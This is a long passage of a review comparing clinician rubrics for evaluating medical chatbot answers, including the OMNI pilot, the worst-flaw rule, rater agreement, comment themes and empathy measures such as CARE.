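| Recognizes Uncertainty | Limits of the evidence, suitable confidence, asking for missing information | No axis |
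| Completeness | Every part of the question, necessary actions and follow-up | Shared an axis with safety |
| Communicates Clearly | Structure, coherence, conciseness, vocabulary, irrelevant content | Communication quality |
| Empathetic | The user's feelings and perspective, care, respectful language | No axis |
| Context Aware | The user's role, location and resources, asking for missing context | Its own axis |
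| Referencing | Credible sources that a reader could find and check | Its own axis |
| Follows Instructions | Requested format and audience, suitable refusals | Its own axis |
| Avoids Coerciveness | Manipulation, promotion, flattery, attempts to keep the user engaged | No axis |

Empathy now has its own domain, but organisation is still rated under Communicates Clearly, along with length, vocabulary and relevance. A low rating in that domain could therefore reflect a problem with any of the four.

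Some faults also belong to two domains. Failing to ask how long a fever has lasted can lose an answer marks under both Recognizes Uncertainty and Context Aware, and omitting an instruction to go to hospital can count against both Safety and Completeness. Cornelisse and colleagues expected some overlap, since the qualities of good care are related, but adding up the ten ratings would count certain faults twice.

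The panel stopped when nobody raised a substantive objection. Cornelisse and colleagues acknowledge that silence or deference can be taken for agreement under this rule. The ten domains therefore reflect one group's judgement about how to divide quality, and another panel might well have split Communicates Clearly too.

### How an assessor reaches a rating

Consider the answer to the woman with chest pain that put "go to hospital now" in its ninth bullet point. An assessor rating it for Communicates Clearly would work through these steps:

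1. Imagine the answer an expert would give to this reader.
2. Start at "strongly disagree".
3. Move up a category only if the answer does nothing that the higher category rules out. The most serious limitation therefore sets the rating.
4. Write a brief reason under the heading "Key Considerations", including for any use of "not applicable".

The buried instruction would probably lower the rating. It might also lower the Safety score, because that domain covers whether the answer clearly emphasises escalation when the case requires it. OMNI's assessors compare the whole answer with the one they have imagined, so unlike raters with a checklist, they can penalise a fault that nobody listed in advance.

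The drawback is that two assessors may imagine different answers. In a questionnaire after the pilot, three of the 15 assessors said they were very confident in forming a suitable expert answer before scoring, four were confident and eight were only somewhat confident. Thirteen found a preparatory meeting with worked examples helpful.

### What the worst-flaw rule leaves out

Medical researchers already use a similar rule to judge the quality of studies of questionnaires and other measures. Under the "worst score counts" principle in their checklist, COSMIN, a single "inadequate" item makes a whole domain inadequate, even if other items were adequate (*Measurement Properties of Caregiver Impact Measures in Pediatric Chronic Gastrointestinal Disorders*). The rationale, according to *Assessing the parent–infant relationship*, is that good methods should not compensate for poor ones. *Measuring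 Violence Against Children*, a review that applied the principle, found that it can give too much weight to a minor concern and argues for leaving researchers more discretion.

The rationale carries over well to Safety, where nine sound recommendations do not make up for a lethal one. It is less convincing for empathy and organisation, since a reader may forgive one clumsy phrase in a kind answer.

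Suppose an assessor privately marked three aspects of clarity from 1 to 4 before settling on a rating. (OMNI has no such sub-scores. They are here only to show what the rule does.)

| Answer | Order | Length | Vocabulary | Worst | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3.3 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.3 |

A and B both score 2 under the worst-flaw rule, although A needs one paragraph moved and B needs rewriting. Averaging would separate A from B, but it would tie A with C, which has no serious fault. A developer couldn't tell from either score that A's problem is its order. The worst-flaw rule discards the number of flaws, their kind and everything the answer did well within the domain, so only a comment can record them.

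OMNI applies the rule inside each domain and has no total score. A warm tone can't offset a dangerous recommendation, but OMNI also has no way to mark the whole answer as unacceptable. *Evaluating large language model-generated oncology nutrition responses* (Ruíz Núñez, 2026) proposes a stricter approach for advice on diet during cancer treatment, in which serious safety concerns would act as vetoes however good the other ratings were. The framework is a proposal for future testing, so it is unknown whether raters would agree on when to use the veto.

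### Four scenarios, four panels

Cornelisse and colleagues tried the rubric on four kinds of task. The number of ratings for each kind is the number of outputs times the number of assessors times the ten domains.

| Scenario | Outputs | Panel | Ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions from Reddit | 150 | 4 medical practitioners | 6,000 |
| Health images and videos | 40 | 4 clinical pharmacists | 1,600 |
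| Continuing education questions in pharmacy | 40 | 3 pharmacy academics | 1,200 |
| Letters from an oncologist to a primary care physician | 20 | 4 medical oncologists | 800 |

The Reddit questions were the 50 most recent on the forum r/AskDocs on 3 June 2025. For each, the team collected the most upvoted reply from a user the forum had tagged as a physician, then put the question to OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same two models answered the pharmacy questions, which came from a casebook on public health. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the letters from ten invented sets of notes on a first cancer consultation. OpenAI and Google models made the images and videos from 20 prompts, some of which asked for unsafe content. All the models date from 2025 and newer ones have since come out, so the pilot is better evidence about the rubric than about current AI.

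Assessors did not know which model had written an answer, but they saw every output with its formatting and links intact. This preserved the output's organisation but probably weakened the blinding, because many assessors could presumably tell a forum reply from a chatbot's.

The paper counts 15 assessors but lists the initials of only 13 people, two of whom sat on both pharmacy panels, so the 15 appears to count panel seats. The other 11 people assessed one scenario each, so a difference between scenarios may come from a stricter panel as easily as from worse output.

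### How closely the assessors agreed

Pairs of assessors on the same panel chose the same option 30.8% to 53.4% of the time, depending on the scenario. When the team merged the two "agree" options and the two "disagree" options, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. Gwet's AC2, which the team calculated without the "not applicable" ratings, ranged from 0.49 to 0.80.

Cornelisse and colleagues take the rise in agreement after merging as a sign that many of the differences were about strength, not direction. That is reasonable, since clinicians who choose "agree" and "strongly agree" hold similar views. But when most ratings are favourable, chance alone produces a lot of directional agreement (82% if nine in ten ratings are favourable). And in the scenario with the lowest agreement, pairs differed about 41% of the time on whether the answer was good or bad in some respect, or on whether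 the domain applied at all.

AC2 corrects for chance, but the team's choice of weights makes it lenient about direction. With quadratic weights on a four-point scale, the credit for a pair of ratings is:

credit = 1 − (number of steps apart / 3)²

Two ratings one step apart get 0.89 credit, two steps apart 0.56, and three steps apart none. "Disagree" and "agree" are one step apart, so two clinicians who disagree about whether an answer is empathetic can get as much credit as two who differ only between "agree" and "strongly agree". The panel had removed the midpoint to make the choice between agreeing and disagreeing matter, but this statistic gives that step the same weight as any other.

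Figures of this size are not unusual. In *Reproducible Generative AI Evaluation for Healthcare*, which Cornelisse and colleagues cite as comparable, pairs of reviewers agreed in 60.6% of evaluations, and a third reviewer settled the rest. The OMNI pilot had no tie-breaker. Cornelisse and colleagues recommend several independent assessors for decisions with clinical consequences, with discussion or adjudication where it suits the purpose.

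Agreement also varied between domains, so the figures for whole scenarios do not show how well clinicians agreed about empathy.

### How the answers scored

For the three text scenarios, the table shows how many domains had more than 90% favourable ratings ("agree" or "strongly agree"), and whether empathy or clarity fell short of that threshold.

| Scenario | Author | Domains above 90% | Empathetic | Communicates Clearly |
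|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9 of 10 | Above | Above |
| Reddit questions | GPT-5 | 7 of 10 | Short | Above |
| Pharmacy questions | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 of 10 | Above | Above |
| Pharmacy questions | GPT-5 | 3 of 10 | Above | Short |
| Oncology letters | Claude Opus 4.1 | 6 of 10 | Short | Short |
| Oncology letters | GPT-5 | 5 of 10 | Short | Above |

Images and videos received much worse ratings. Both companies' models had more than 30% unfavourable ratings in every domain except Avoids Coerciveness. Referencing was the most widespread weakness, with at least 10% unfavourable ratings for both models in all four scenarios.

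On the Reddit questions, GPT-5 received more unfavourable ratings for empathy than Gemini did. The difference was statistically significant but small, with a Cramér's V of 0.19 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1. The test pooled the ratings of all four assessors, counting four opinions of one answer as four separate observations, so it probably overstates how certain the difference is. Cornelisse and colleagues describe their model comparisons as hypotheses for later studies. They found no significant difference between the two models' letters in any domain, but with only ten letters from each model, they could have missed a moderate difference.

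The physicians' Reddit replies fared far worse than the models' answers, scoring lower in every domain except Referencing, where the scores were similar. In nine of the ten domains, at least 45% of the physicians' ratings were unfavourable. The physicians were volunteers posting on a forum, and the team included their replies as examples of what people find online, not as a benchmark for medical care. The worst-flaw rule also puts brief replies at a disadvantage, because one missing warning can determine the ratings for both Safety and Completeness, however sensible the rest of the reply is.

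The percentages leave out "not applicable" ratings, which were common in some domains. For Reddit questions, they made up more than 30% of the Referencing ratings. For letters, they made up more than half of the ratings in each of two domains, Referencing and Avoids Coerciveness. For images and videos, they made up more than 30% of the ratings in Referencing, Recognizes Uncertainty and Empathetic.

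High rates like these change what a score means. If two of four assessors think an anatomical diagram doesn't need empathy, a third finds it considerate and the fourth finds it cold, the published figure is 50% unfavourable, based on only two opinions. Referencing has the same problem, because one clinician could mark an answer without sources "strongly disagree" while another marks it "not applicable", thinking a forum question needs none.

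### What the comments add

Cornelisse sorted the comments into themes, taking each domain separately and drawing the themes from the comments themselves. Kousa, who had not helped to develop the rubric or rate the outputs, then reviewed the coding without knowing who had written which comment. The table lists the six most common themes in each scenario.

| Scenario | Criticism | Praise |
|---|---|---|
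| Reddit questions | Factual errors (40), irrelevant or overly verbose content (35), no references (33), failure to seek clarification (22), failure to acknowledge the user's emotions (19) | Factually or clinically sound (19) |
| Images and videos | No references (85), factual errors (58), missing context not identified or queried (54), inadequate attention to safety (46), inaccuracy through omission (45), misleading visuals (43) | None in the top six |
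| Pharmacy questions | Key components missing (73), no references (44) | Clear communication (53), adequate safety (36), followed the prompt's requirements (36), factually or clinically sound (35) |
| Oncology letters | Insensitivity or lack of patient perspective (24), structural or logical inconsistency (22) | Clear communication (29), factually or clinically sound (24), respectful tone (24), acknowledged uncertainty (23) |

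On the Reddit questions, verbosity was the second most common theme, yet more than 90% of each model's ratings for Communicates Clearly were favourable. These results are compatible because a clinician who found an answer a little long could still choose "agree" and give the length as the reason for not choosing "strongly agree". A developer who saw only the favourable percentages would have had no reason to shorten the answers.

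The 19 comments about emotion suggest that answers often received low empathy ratings because they did not address the user's feelings. The paper gives the themes for the scenario as a whole, without separating the chatbots' answers from the physicians' replies, so some of these comments may be about physicians' replies. The finding therefore may not explain why GPT-5's empathy ratings were lower than Gemini's.

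The letters are the best example of what a score leaves out. Neither model reached 90% favourable ratings for empathy, but the oncologists praised the respectful tone as often as they complained of insensitivity or a missing patient perspective, with 24 comments each. The "empathetic" rating covers both respectful language and attention to a person's perspective, and under the worst-flaw rule a letter with only the first would still get a low rating. For example, a letter could refer to the patient courteously and never mention that she is afraid of losing her job during chemotherapy, which her primary care physician would want to know. Instructing the model to be more courteous, as someone who saw only the score might do, would not add that missing information.

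Comments on organisation were also mixed. Oncologists praised clear communication in 29 comments and criticised structural or logical inconsistency in 22, a substantial number given that each domain had only 80 ratings in this scenario. A letter can have clear sentences but parts that don't fit together, for instance if treatment starts next week in the summary but can't start until after a scan in the plan. The praise and criticism may also concern different letters, or oncologists may have disagreed about the same one.

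Even the theme "Structural or logical inconsistency" could be narrower. It covers both sections in the wrong order, which call for rearranging the letter, and statements that contradict each other, which call for correcting it. Coding can merge faults just as a rubric can, and a developer who needed to tell these two apart would have to go back to the comments.

Survey researchers have long used written answers to check how people understood a question. In *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments* (2017), Singer and Couper describe asking people to allow the use of data that a web survey records automatically, such as how someone goes about answering it. They explained that they never tracked anyone's browsing, but many of the written reasons mentioned fears that someone would tamper with the respondent's computer. The researchers learned from these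 reasons that their explanation had failed, which they could not have learned from a count of refusals. OMNI's comments could similarly show how assessors understood "Empathetic". In a letter between two doctors, one assessor might look for courtesy to the colleague and another for concern about the patient, and their ratings alone would not reveal this difference.

### Can the comments reveal a missing domain?

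OMNI's assessors wrote their comments within the ten domains, to justify the ratings they had just given. The comments are therefore good evidence of the detail a rating loses within a domain, but much weaker evidence of qualities the rubric doesn't cover.

O'Cathain and Thomas (2004), in *"Any other comments?" Open questions on questionnaires*, describe the general comment box at the end of a form as a possible "safety net" for issues the researchers had not thought of, but warn that the preceding questions may suggest to people what they are supposed to write about. The warning applies more strongly to OMNI, where each comment had a domain name above it. The common themes stay close to the rubric's wording. Conciseness, seeking clarification, the user's feelings and perspectives, and structure all appear in the guidance assessors had in front of them. An assessor who thought an answer would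 leave a patient too discouraged to see a doctor would have had to fit the point under Safety or Empathetic, or leave it out. A general comment box filled in before assessors saw the domains would be a better test of what the rubric misses.

The theme counts are also a poor guide to how common each fault was. Assessors left 4,010 comments for 9,600 ratings, so at least 58% of ratings had no written reason, assuming no more than one comment per rating. People who choose to write may differ from those who do not. O'Cathain and Thomas cite a survey of nurses on a British telephone advice service, in which those whose job satisfaction had "worsened a lot" were over-represented among the nurses who added comments. OMNI's assessors may likewise have written more often when something annoyed them. O'Cathain and Thomas also note that an issue may matter to many people who did not mention it. Clinicians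 noted unacknowledged emotion in 19 comments, but the number of answers with that fault could be a good deal higher.

Across the four scenarios, the top six themes add up to 922 mentions, or at most 23% of the assessors' comments. The remaining comments concern less frequent points, which could easily include a rare but serious fault.

A different design might give more representative reasons. Singer and Couper describe the sociologist Howard Schuman's 1966 proposal to ask respondents to explain a random selection of their answers. The OMNI form could require a reason for perhaps one rating in five, chosen at random, and leave the other reasons optional. Assessors would write less than they did in the pilot, and the required comments would represent favourable and unfavourable ratings in their true proportions.

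Twelve of the 15 assessors saw value in extra "plug-in" domains for certain projects. The examples were resistance to made-up content, reproducibility, speed and cost, none of which would separate organisation from vocabulary or add a finer measure of empathy. Nine assessors also thought that some projects could drop domains. Cornelisse and colleagues present OMNI as a common standard for many health uses, and a review by Yang, Ko and Woo also called for standardised frameworks. The assessors, however, evidently expected to adapt OMNI.

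The assessors also had a stake in the rubric, since they were all investigators on the study. All 15 would reuse or recommend OMNI, eight without changes and seven with minor ones, but this is weaker evidence than the same response from clinicians outside the team would be. Two had also helped refine the rubric. Cornelisse and colleagues compared those two with the other assessors and found no meaningful differences in ratings or feedback. This suggests that the two didn't skew the results, but it can't show whether outside clinicians would apply the domains in the same way. The assessors had all trained in Australia, and no patients took part, so the empathy ratings record what clinicians think a patient would want.

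It is also unclear how long collecting reasons takes, because the team did not time the assessments. Each answer requires ten judgements and up to ten notes. That may be manageable for 20 letters, but a developer who wanted to test thousands of answers would need to know how much clinician time to plan for.

Finally, every output was a reply to a single message, and the team generated only one per prompt. This matters most for the 22 comments about failure to seek clarification. In a real conversation, a good first reply to a vague message might be one short question, followed by advice once the user answers. In the pilot, that reply would have looked incomplete because the exchange ended there. The set-up rewarded answers that covered every possibility at once, which are the answers clinicians are most likely to find too long.

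## What clinicians' comments showed in smaller studies

Other research teams have collected far fewer written reasons for raters' scores than the OMNI pilot did, and some publish none. Their studies are still useful because several teams changed their rubric or chatbot after reading the raters' comments, which also revealed problems with empathy and organisation that the scores did not show.

### A difference in clarity without a reason

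Bone stress injuries come from repeated loading without enough recovery, and they are common among runners and dancers. In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility* (2026), Gandini, Lindskog and colleagues put ten questions about these injuries to five chatbots in October 2025. The questions came from an international consensus among specialists. Five experts, each with at least 15 years of experience, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on seven of the QUEST dimensions: accuracy, comprehensiveness, understanding, reasoning, clarity, harm and trust. They did not rate empathy, which is understandable for technical questions about imaging and surgery.

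The median accuracy score was 4 for every chatbot, with no significant difference between them. Clarity scores differed, with a median of 3 for Anthropic's Claude and 4 for ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Perplexity. But Claude tied with ChatGPT for the highest comprehensiveness score, 4.5. The experts largely agreed about clarity, with an AC2 of 0.84, although the researchers used the same lenient weights as the OMNI team.

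Gandini and colleagues suggest possible reasons for the lower score. They observed that Claude wrote long answers with many bullet points, that ChatGPT favoured tables, and that some answers did not clearly emphasise the key clinical points. They conclude that organisation, format and readability are hard to capture with structured scoring. These are the researchers' own remarks. They report no written comments from the five raters, so it is unclear whether the raters marked Claude down for its length, bullet points or vocabulary. The study also didn't test whether raters could score organisation, because it defined clarity only as whether an answer was clear, understandable and straightforward.

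Before the experts saw the answers, the researchers also removed all reference lists and each chatbot's typical opening and closing phrases, to make the chatbots harder to recognise. If those phrases included a direct answer or advice on when to seek help, the ratings could not reflect it. The missing references matter most for the trust ratings. The researchers praised Perplexity for its traceable sources, but the experts rated their trust in its answers without seeing the references.

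For *Cancer-Myth* (2025), researchers reformatted human answers to look like a chatbot's, so that physicians would judge the content and not the presentation. They put a summary sentence before each paragraph, turned text into lists and removed links. The physicians' ratings therefore can't show how well organised the original human answers were.

### Comments that led to a new definition of safety

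Some hospitals ask patients about housing, food, transport and safety at home, since problems with these can affect their health. In *Iterative Multidisciplinary Development and Evaluation of a Patient-Facing Social Determinants of Health* (2026), a University of Colorado team tested a chatbot that asks such questions. A social worker played the patients in 27 invented cases. Three team members (a social worker, a nurse practitioner and a physician) judged each conversation using a rubric of ten yes-or-no items, and wrote comments on both the chatbot and the rubric.

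The safety item asked whether the chatbot recognised and responded appropriately to crises and immediate needs. The physician marked it as met in 93% of conversations, the social worker in 59% and the nurse practitioner in 56%. Kappa was −0.04, which means no agreement beyond chance. (The paper also gives an "agreement" of 69% for this item, but that figure matches the average of the three raters' percentages. It therefore shows how often they marked the item as met, not how often they agreed.)

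The comments suggested that the raters and the chatbot's designers disagreed about what it should do in an emergency. The designers had instructed it to stop the conversation and alert staff when it detected one, but the raters expected it to ask more questions first. The physician wrote that if a patient reported trouble breathing, the chatbot should ask how severe it was and how long it had lasted before deciding whether to stop. The physician had given the highest safety scores of any rater, so this criticism would have been hard to detect from the scores alone.

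The team renamed the item to cover only the recognition of physical and mental health emergencies. It also decided that the chatbot should ask patients with a possible emergency whether they had a new medical complaint and, if so, tell them to press their call light. The new name is more precise, but the team has not yet reported whether raters agree more closely with it. Letting a chatbot's developers redefine the criteria after seeing its results is also risky, because they can rule a valid criticism out of scope. One author, who co-founded the company that plans to deploy the chatbot, designed the chatbot's instructions but did not rate any conversations.

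Another comment concerned both empathy and organisation. When asked whether the chatbot's language was clear, empathetic, respectful and culturally appropriate, reviewers gave favourable ratings 99% of the time. But the social worker wrote that one conversation had ended so abruptly that "I think the person would have felt abandoned". The chatbot's wording was kind enough to pass, but the conversation lacked a proper ending, so the team decided that the chatbot should ask about any other concerns and explain what would happen next before closing.

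### How graders of patient messages chose empathy

Researchers at the Mayo Clinic compared staff replies to prostate cancer patients' messages with replies from a system based on GPT-4, and first reported the results in 2024. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2026) describes how they developed the rubric. They began with completeness, correctness, conciseness and trustworthiness, and asked two clinicians to try these criteria on small batches of replies.

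The clinicians found it hard to judge trustworthiness from a patient's point of view, so they considered replacing it with positivity or empathy. One pointed out that positivity was about the number of positive words, while empathy was about understanding the patient's situation. The team chose empathy. It also replaced conciseness with clarity, a single score covering plain language, explanations of medical terms and logical organisation. This left the rubric with no item for length.

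The original paper, *Retrospective Comparative Analysis of Prostate Cancer In-Basket Messages* (Hao, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), reported nearly identical average clarity scores, 4.91 out of 5 for the model and 4.90 for staff. The empathy scores differed more, at 4.71 for the model and 4.52 for staff. Graders could also leave comments, but the researchers published only a word cloud and a short summary noting that side effects, proper assessment and clarity came up often. A word cloud shows how often a word appears, so "clear" and "not clear" would both make "clear" larger. Readers can't tell whether the graders were praising clarity or asking for more of it.

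One published example shows more about how the graders understood empathy. A man wrote that his urine stream had slowed to a dribble after his first radiation treatment. The staff reply asked whether he could empty his bladder fully and needed to go more often, and promised him a plan once he had answered. The model's reply thanked him for writing and listed suggestions about fluids, bladder training, an over-the-counter medicine and keeping a log. According to the paper's *Supplementary Information*, both replies scored 5.0 for clarity, but the staff reply scored 5.0 for empathy and the model's scored 3.3.

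Neither reply says much about the man's feelings. The graders may have seen more empathy in the staff reply because it addressed his particular problem, which fits a definition of clinical empathy that includes acting on what one has understood. The model's reply averaged only 2.3 for correctness, and the graders' view of its medical advice may also have affected its empathy score. They left no comment on this pair, so either explanation is possible. The researchers chose this pair as an example of staff doing better, so it is not typical of the whole set.

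It is unclear whether the revisions made the graders more consistent. In the final round, Krippendorff's alpha for clarity was 0.75, which suggests fairly good agreement, but the intraclass correlation for a single rater was 0.04, which suggests almost none. Both had been −0.16 in the previous round. The researchers do not explain why alpha rose so much more than the correlation, but they warn that a few graders working on a small sample could cause "a false change in the evaluation metric".

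### Comments that explained low scores

The comments in *AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) are more useful to developers. In this benchmark, one language model plays a doctor and another plays a patient. Three physicians rated 20 of the conversations from 1 to 10. The model playing the doctor averaged 6.2 for realism and 5.8 for empathy, which was the lowest of the four averages.

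The physicians criticised the doctor for poor opening statements, basic errors, too much focus on one diagnosis and a lack of diligence. On empathy, Schmidgall and colleagues write that the doctor kept a neutral tone and went straight to symptoms and medical history without first asking an inviting question. A developer could respond by changing how the conversation begins. The opening appears in the explanations of both scores, so one fault may have lowered both.

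The three physicians were also authors of the paper, so it is hard to separate their comments as raters from the team's later conclusions. The paper doesn't report how many comments mentioned each fault. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old.

*Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026) compared the themes in clinicians' written feedback with the scores. Complaints about missing information were associated with moderately lower scores, while accuracy, up-to-date content and correct medication details appeared to matter most for clinicians' trust. The researchers traced the missing information to the records supplied to the model, which lacked the medication details a rater expected.

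### What specialists valued but did not score

Two answers can also get similar scores even when experts clearly prefer one. Lozano, Ihara and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization*, asked ten specialists each to summarise the research on one clinical question, and had three language models summarise the same research. The specialists then rated the summaries for questions other than their own, without knowing who had written them.

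Human summaries and those from the best model, Anthropic's Sonnet, did not differ significantly on any score. Both averaged 9.52 out of 10 for conciseness, and they were almost level on correctness (9.14 and 9.12). Even so, specialists choosing among four summaries preferred the human one in 26 of 50 evaluations. This preference showed slightly in the usefulness scores, where the gap was largest (8.14 for humans and 7.34 for Sonnet, p = 0.057).

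The scoring method may explain part of the mismatch. For correctness, completeness and conciseness, raters started at 10 and took off a point for each flaw, so a summary could lose points for repetition but not gain any for a particularly good structure. When explaining which summary they thought a human had written, the specialists mentioned the focus of the information in 14 comments and its flow in eight. They were explaining guesses about authorship, not preferences, and 18 of the 50 guesses were wrong, so some specialists may have credited a human writer with the flow of a model's summary.

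Doctors' edits can reveal similar gaps. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors in India answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. They wrote some answers from scratch and based others on GPT-4o drafts, which they either edited themselves or told the model how to change. Other doctors in the group then rated the answers for accuracy, completeness and potential harm. The answers based on drafts did better on all three and were nearly four times as long.

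In focus groups, the doctors complained that the drafts were too long and too formal. One described "a maze of information". Sharma and colleagues counted 63 deletions, 43 additions, 27 corrections and nine cases of rewording or restructuring among the doctors' changes. The rating form had no item for length or tone, so a long answer could earn credit for completeness without losing any for being tiring to read.

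The nine cases of rewording or restructuring probably understate the problem. Deleting a needless sentence also makes the important one easier to find. And the doctors admitted leaving text alone when it was "not completely wrong", so their edits don't show everything they would have written differently.

### Organisation as a separate score

Gandini and colleagues are right that organisation is hard to score, but an older scale for clinical notes, the nine-item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), shows that it is possible. Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Current and future state of evaluation of large language models*, explain that one PDQI-9 item assesses whether a note's organisation helps the reader follow the patient's clinical course. They also found that evaluators of model-written text often concentrate on content and assume that fluency, including coherence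 and readability, is adequate.

In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), researchers at the University of Wisconsin and their colleagues adapted the scale for summaries written by language models. The new version, PDSQI-9, has separate items for whether a summary is organised, comprehensible and succinct. Other rubrics combine these qualities or leave some out.

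| Rubric | Closest item to organisation | What the item covers |
|---|---|---|
| PDSQI-9 | Organized | A structure that helps the reader understand the patient's clinical course |
| Hao and colleagues, patient messages | Clarity | Plain language, explained terms and logical structure |
| Gandini and colleagues, bone stress injuries | Clarity | Whether the answer is clear, understandable and straightforward |
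| Lozano and colleagues, headache research | Conciseness | Length, unnecessary information and repetition |
| Sharma and colleagues, cataract questions | None | Not applicable |

Seven physicians used PDSQI-9 to complete 779 evaluations of summaries. The researchers ran a factor analysis, which looks for items whose scores rise and fall together, and settled on four factors: organisation, clarity, accuracy and utility. This suggests that physicians can tell a badly organised summary from an unclear one, and that a single clarity score loses information. However, the four factors accounted for only 58% of the variation, so the separation is far from complete.

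Organisation scores fell slightly as the original notes got longer (correlation −0.19), as one would expect if longer records are harder to put in order. Reliability was high, at 0.867, but this figure is for the panel's averaged scores across the whole instrument, not the organisation item alone. The researchers also deliberately produced some bad summaries, which probably made it easier for raters to agree.

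The item would need new wording for answers to patients. A doctor reading a medical history may want events in the order they happened, while a patient with an urgent problem needs to know what to do first.

### Experiments with order and format

Researchers could test how much organisation matters by giving people the same sentences in different orders. Recent experiments come close, but each differs in an important way.

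Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, showed 278 people AI summaries and customer reviews of products and varied which came first. Order had a larger effect than anything else they tested. The source people saw first anchored their opinion, and only customer reviews could shift it later. A patient who first reads a list of harmless explanations might be similarly slow to accept a later warning, but the experiment did not test health advice or the order of points within one answer.

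In *A randomized control trial of re-designed and shorter research informed consent forms*, participants read a long, medium or short form and answered 14 questions testing their understanding of it. Those with the medium form got 79.3% right, compared with 65.7% for the long form and 69.3% for the short one. Yet between 93% and 97% of each group felt well informed or very well informed, with no significant difference between the groups, which shows that readers can understand noticeably less without feeling less informed. The forms differed in length as well as design, so the trial can't isolate the effect of organisation.

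Format also involves trade-offs. In *Plain Language Summarization of Environmental Health Research Using Generative AI*, community members who compared several kinds of summary found it hard to pick out the key messages in a 600-word narrative. They found a 300-word version with bullet points easier to skim but sometimes fragmented. The two versions also differed in reading level, so format was not the only possible cause. In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, 22 people chose between ways of showing a diagnostic system's reasoning. Eight preferred highlighted text, five a decision tree, three a table and two a flowchart, and four had no clear favourite.

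### What themes in comments can establish

Thematic analysis sorts comments into recurring themes by a stated procedure. It can show that raters have a concern and, if their comments are detailed enough, why. One comment may be enough. The social worker's remark about the abrupt ending identified a gap in the chatbot's design, even if no other conversation had the same fault.

As with the OMNI comments, theme counts are a poor guide to how common a fault is. In the headache study, each of the ten specialists wrote five comments about authorship, so the eight mentions of flow could have come from eight specialists or from only two. Small samples can also miss a fault altogether. If 5% of a chatbot's conversations contain a fault, a random sample of 20 has about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of including none of them.

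The themes also depend on who sorts the comments and what the raters were asked. In the social-needs study, the three raters grouped their own comments without a codebook (a list of defined themes). Another team might have put the abrupt ending under organisation instead of patient engagement. The headache specialists were explaining which summary seemed human, so they had reason to mention typing errors, and these came up in four comments. They might not have mentioned them if asked which summary would help them most.

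Clinicians' comments are even weaker evidence of what matters to patients. The eye doctors thought long answers would confuse patients, but no patients took part in their study. The social worker was guessing how a real person would have felt. The prostate cancer graders dropped trustworthiness because they found it so hard to judge on patients' behalf, but they still scored empathy, which also meant judging whether a reply would make the patient "feel heard and cared for".

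## Blinded comparisons that rate empathy

Most studies of chatbot empathy use the same approach as the Mayo Clinic graders, who scored whether a reply would make a patient "feel heard and cared for". Someone other than the patient rates a written reply on a scale, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it. Chatbots have scored higher than people in most of these comparisons, often by a wide margin. Researchers disagree about what the margin means, partly because the scale is usually a single question that nobody has validated.

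### What counts as clinical empathy

In *Empathy and quality of care*, Mercer and Reynolds (2002) define clinical empathy as understanding a patient, communicating that understanding and acting on it. The best-known patient questionnaire is based on this definition. They also expect the clinician to check that the understanding is accurate, which takes at least two messages. A doctor can write "it sounds as though the waiting is the worst of it", but only the patient's answer shows whether that was right. A study that collects one reply to each question can't observe this step.

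Other researchers divide empathy differently, into cognitive empathy (grasping what someone feels), emotional empathy (sharing the feeling) and motivational empathy (wanting to help). *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026) concerns relationship advice written by people and by language models. After a first experiment, the researchers expected readers to rate the models' advice higher than the human advice for cognitive and motivational empathy, but not for emotional empathy. A single empathy score would hide that difference. Howcroft, Benford and colleagues (2026) note in *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* that studies of health AI use the word "empathy" inconsistently and often don't make clear how they assessed it.

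### How patients rate human clinicians

Patients use the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure to rate a consultation they have just had. It has ten items, each scored from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent), so totals run from 10 to 50. The table groups the items loosely by the three parts of the definition.

| Part of clinical empathy | Closest CARE items |
|---|---|
| Understanding | Letting you tell your story; really listening; being interested in you as a whole person; fully understanding your concerns |
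| Communicating it | Making you feel at ease; showing care and compassion; being positive; explaining things clearly |
| Acting on it | Helping you to take control; making a plan of action with you |

Bikker, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses*, tested the measure on 774 consultations with 17 nurses in Scotland. As they had predicted, scores correlated fairly well with patients' overall satisfaction (0.54) and only weakly with whether patients felt better able to cope with their health (0.19). Most chatbot studies lack this kind of validation.

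CARE has its own weaknesses. In Bikker and colleagues' study, 48% of patients gave the maximum score, which makes it hard to tell a good nurse from an excellent one. Partly for that reason, the nurses' average scores were close together. So the researchers needed about 60 ratings per nurse to reach a reliability of 0.6, which they consider enough for training but not for high-stakes decisions. Scores on the ten items were also so closely correlated that the items behaved like one scale. A low total therefore wouldn't show whether a nurse had failed to understand the patient or had understood and done nothing.

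Other instruments include the Medical Interview Satisfaction Scale, on which patients rate statements such as "I really felt understood by my doctor", and the Jefferson Scale of Empathy, which health professionals and students fill in about themselves. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Generation to Collaboration* that the Jefferson and CARE scales were designed for human interactions, so applying them directly to a model's text is problematic. For instance, someone reading a single written reply cannot judge "letting you tell your story".

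### One question about bedside manner

Most chatbot studies use a much shorter measure from *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023). The team randomly selected 195 questions that verified physicians had answered on Reddit's r/AskDocs, the forum the OMNI researchers later used. In December 2022, they put the same questions to ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5.

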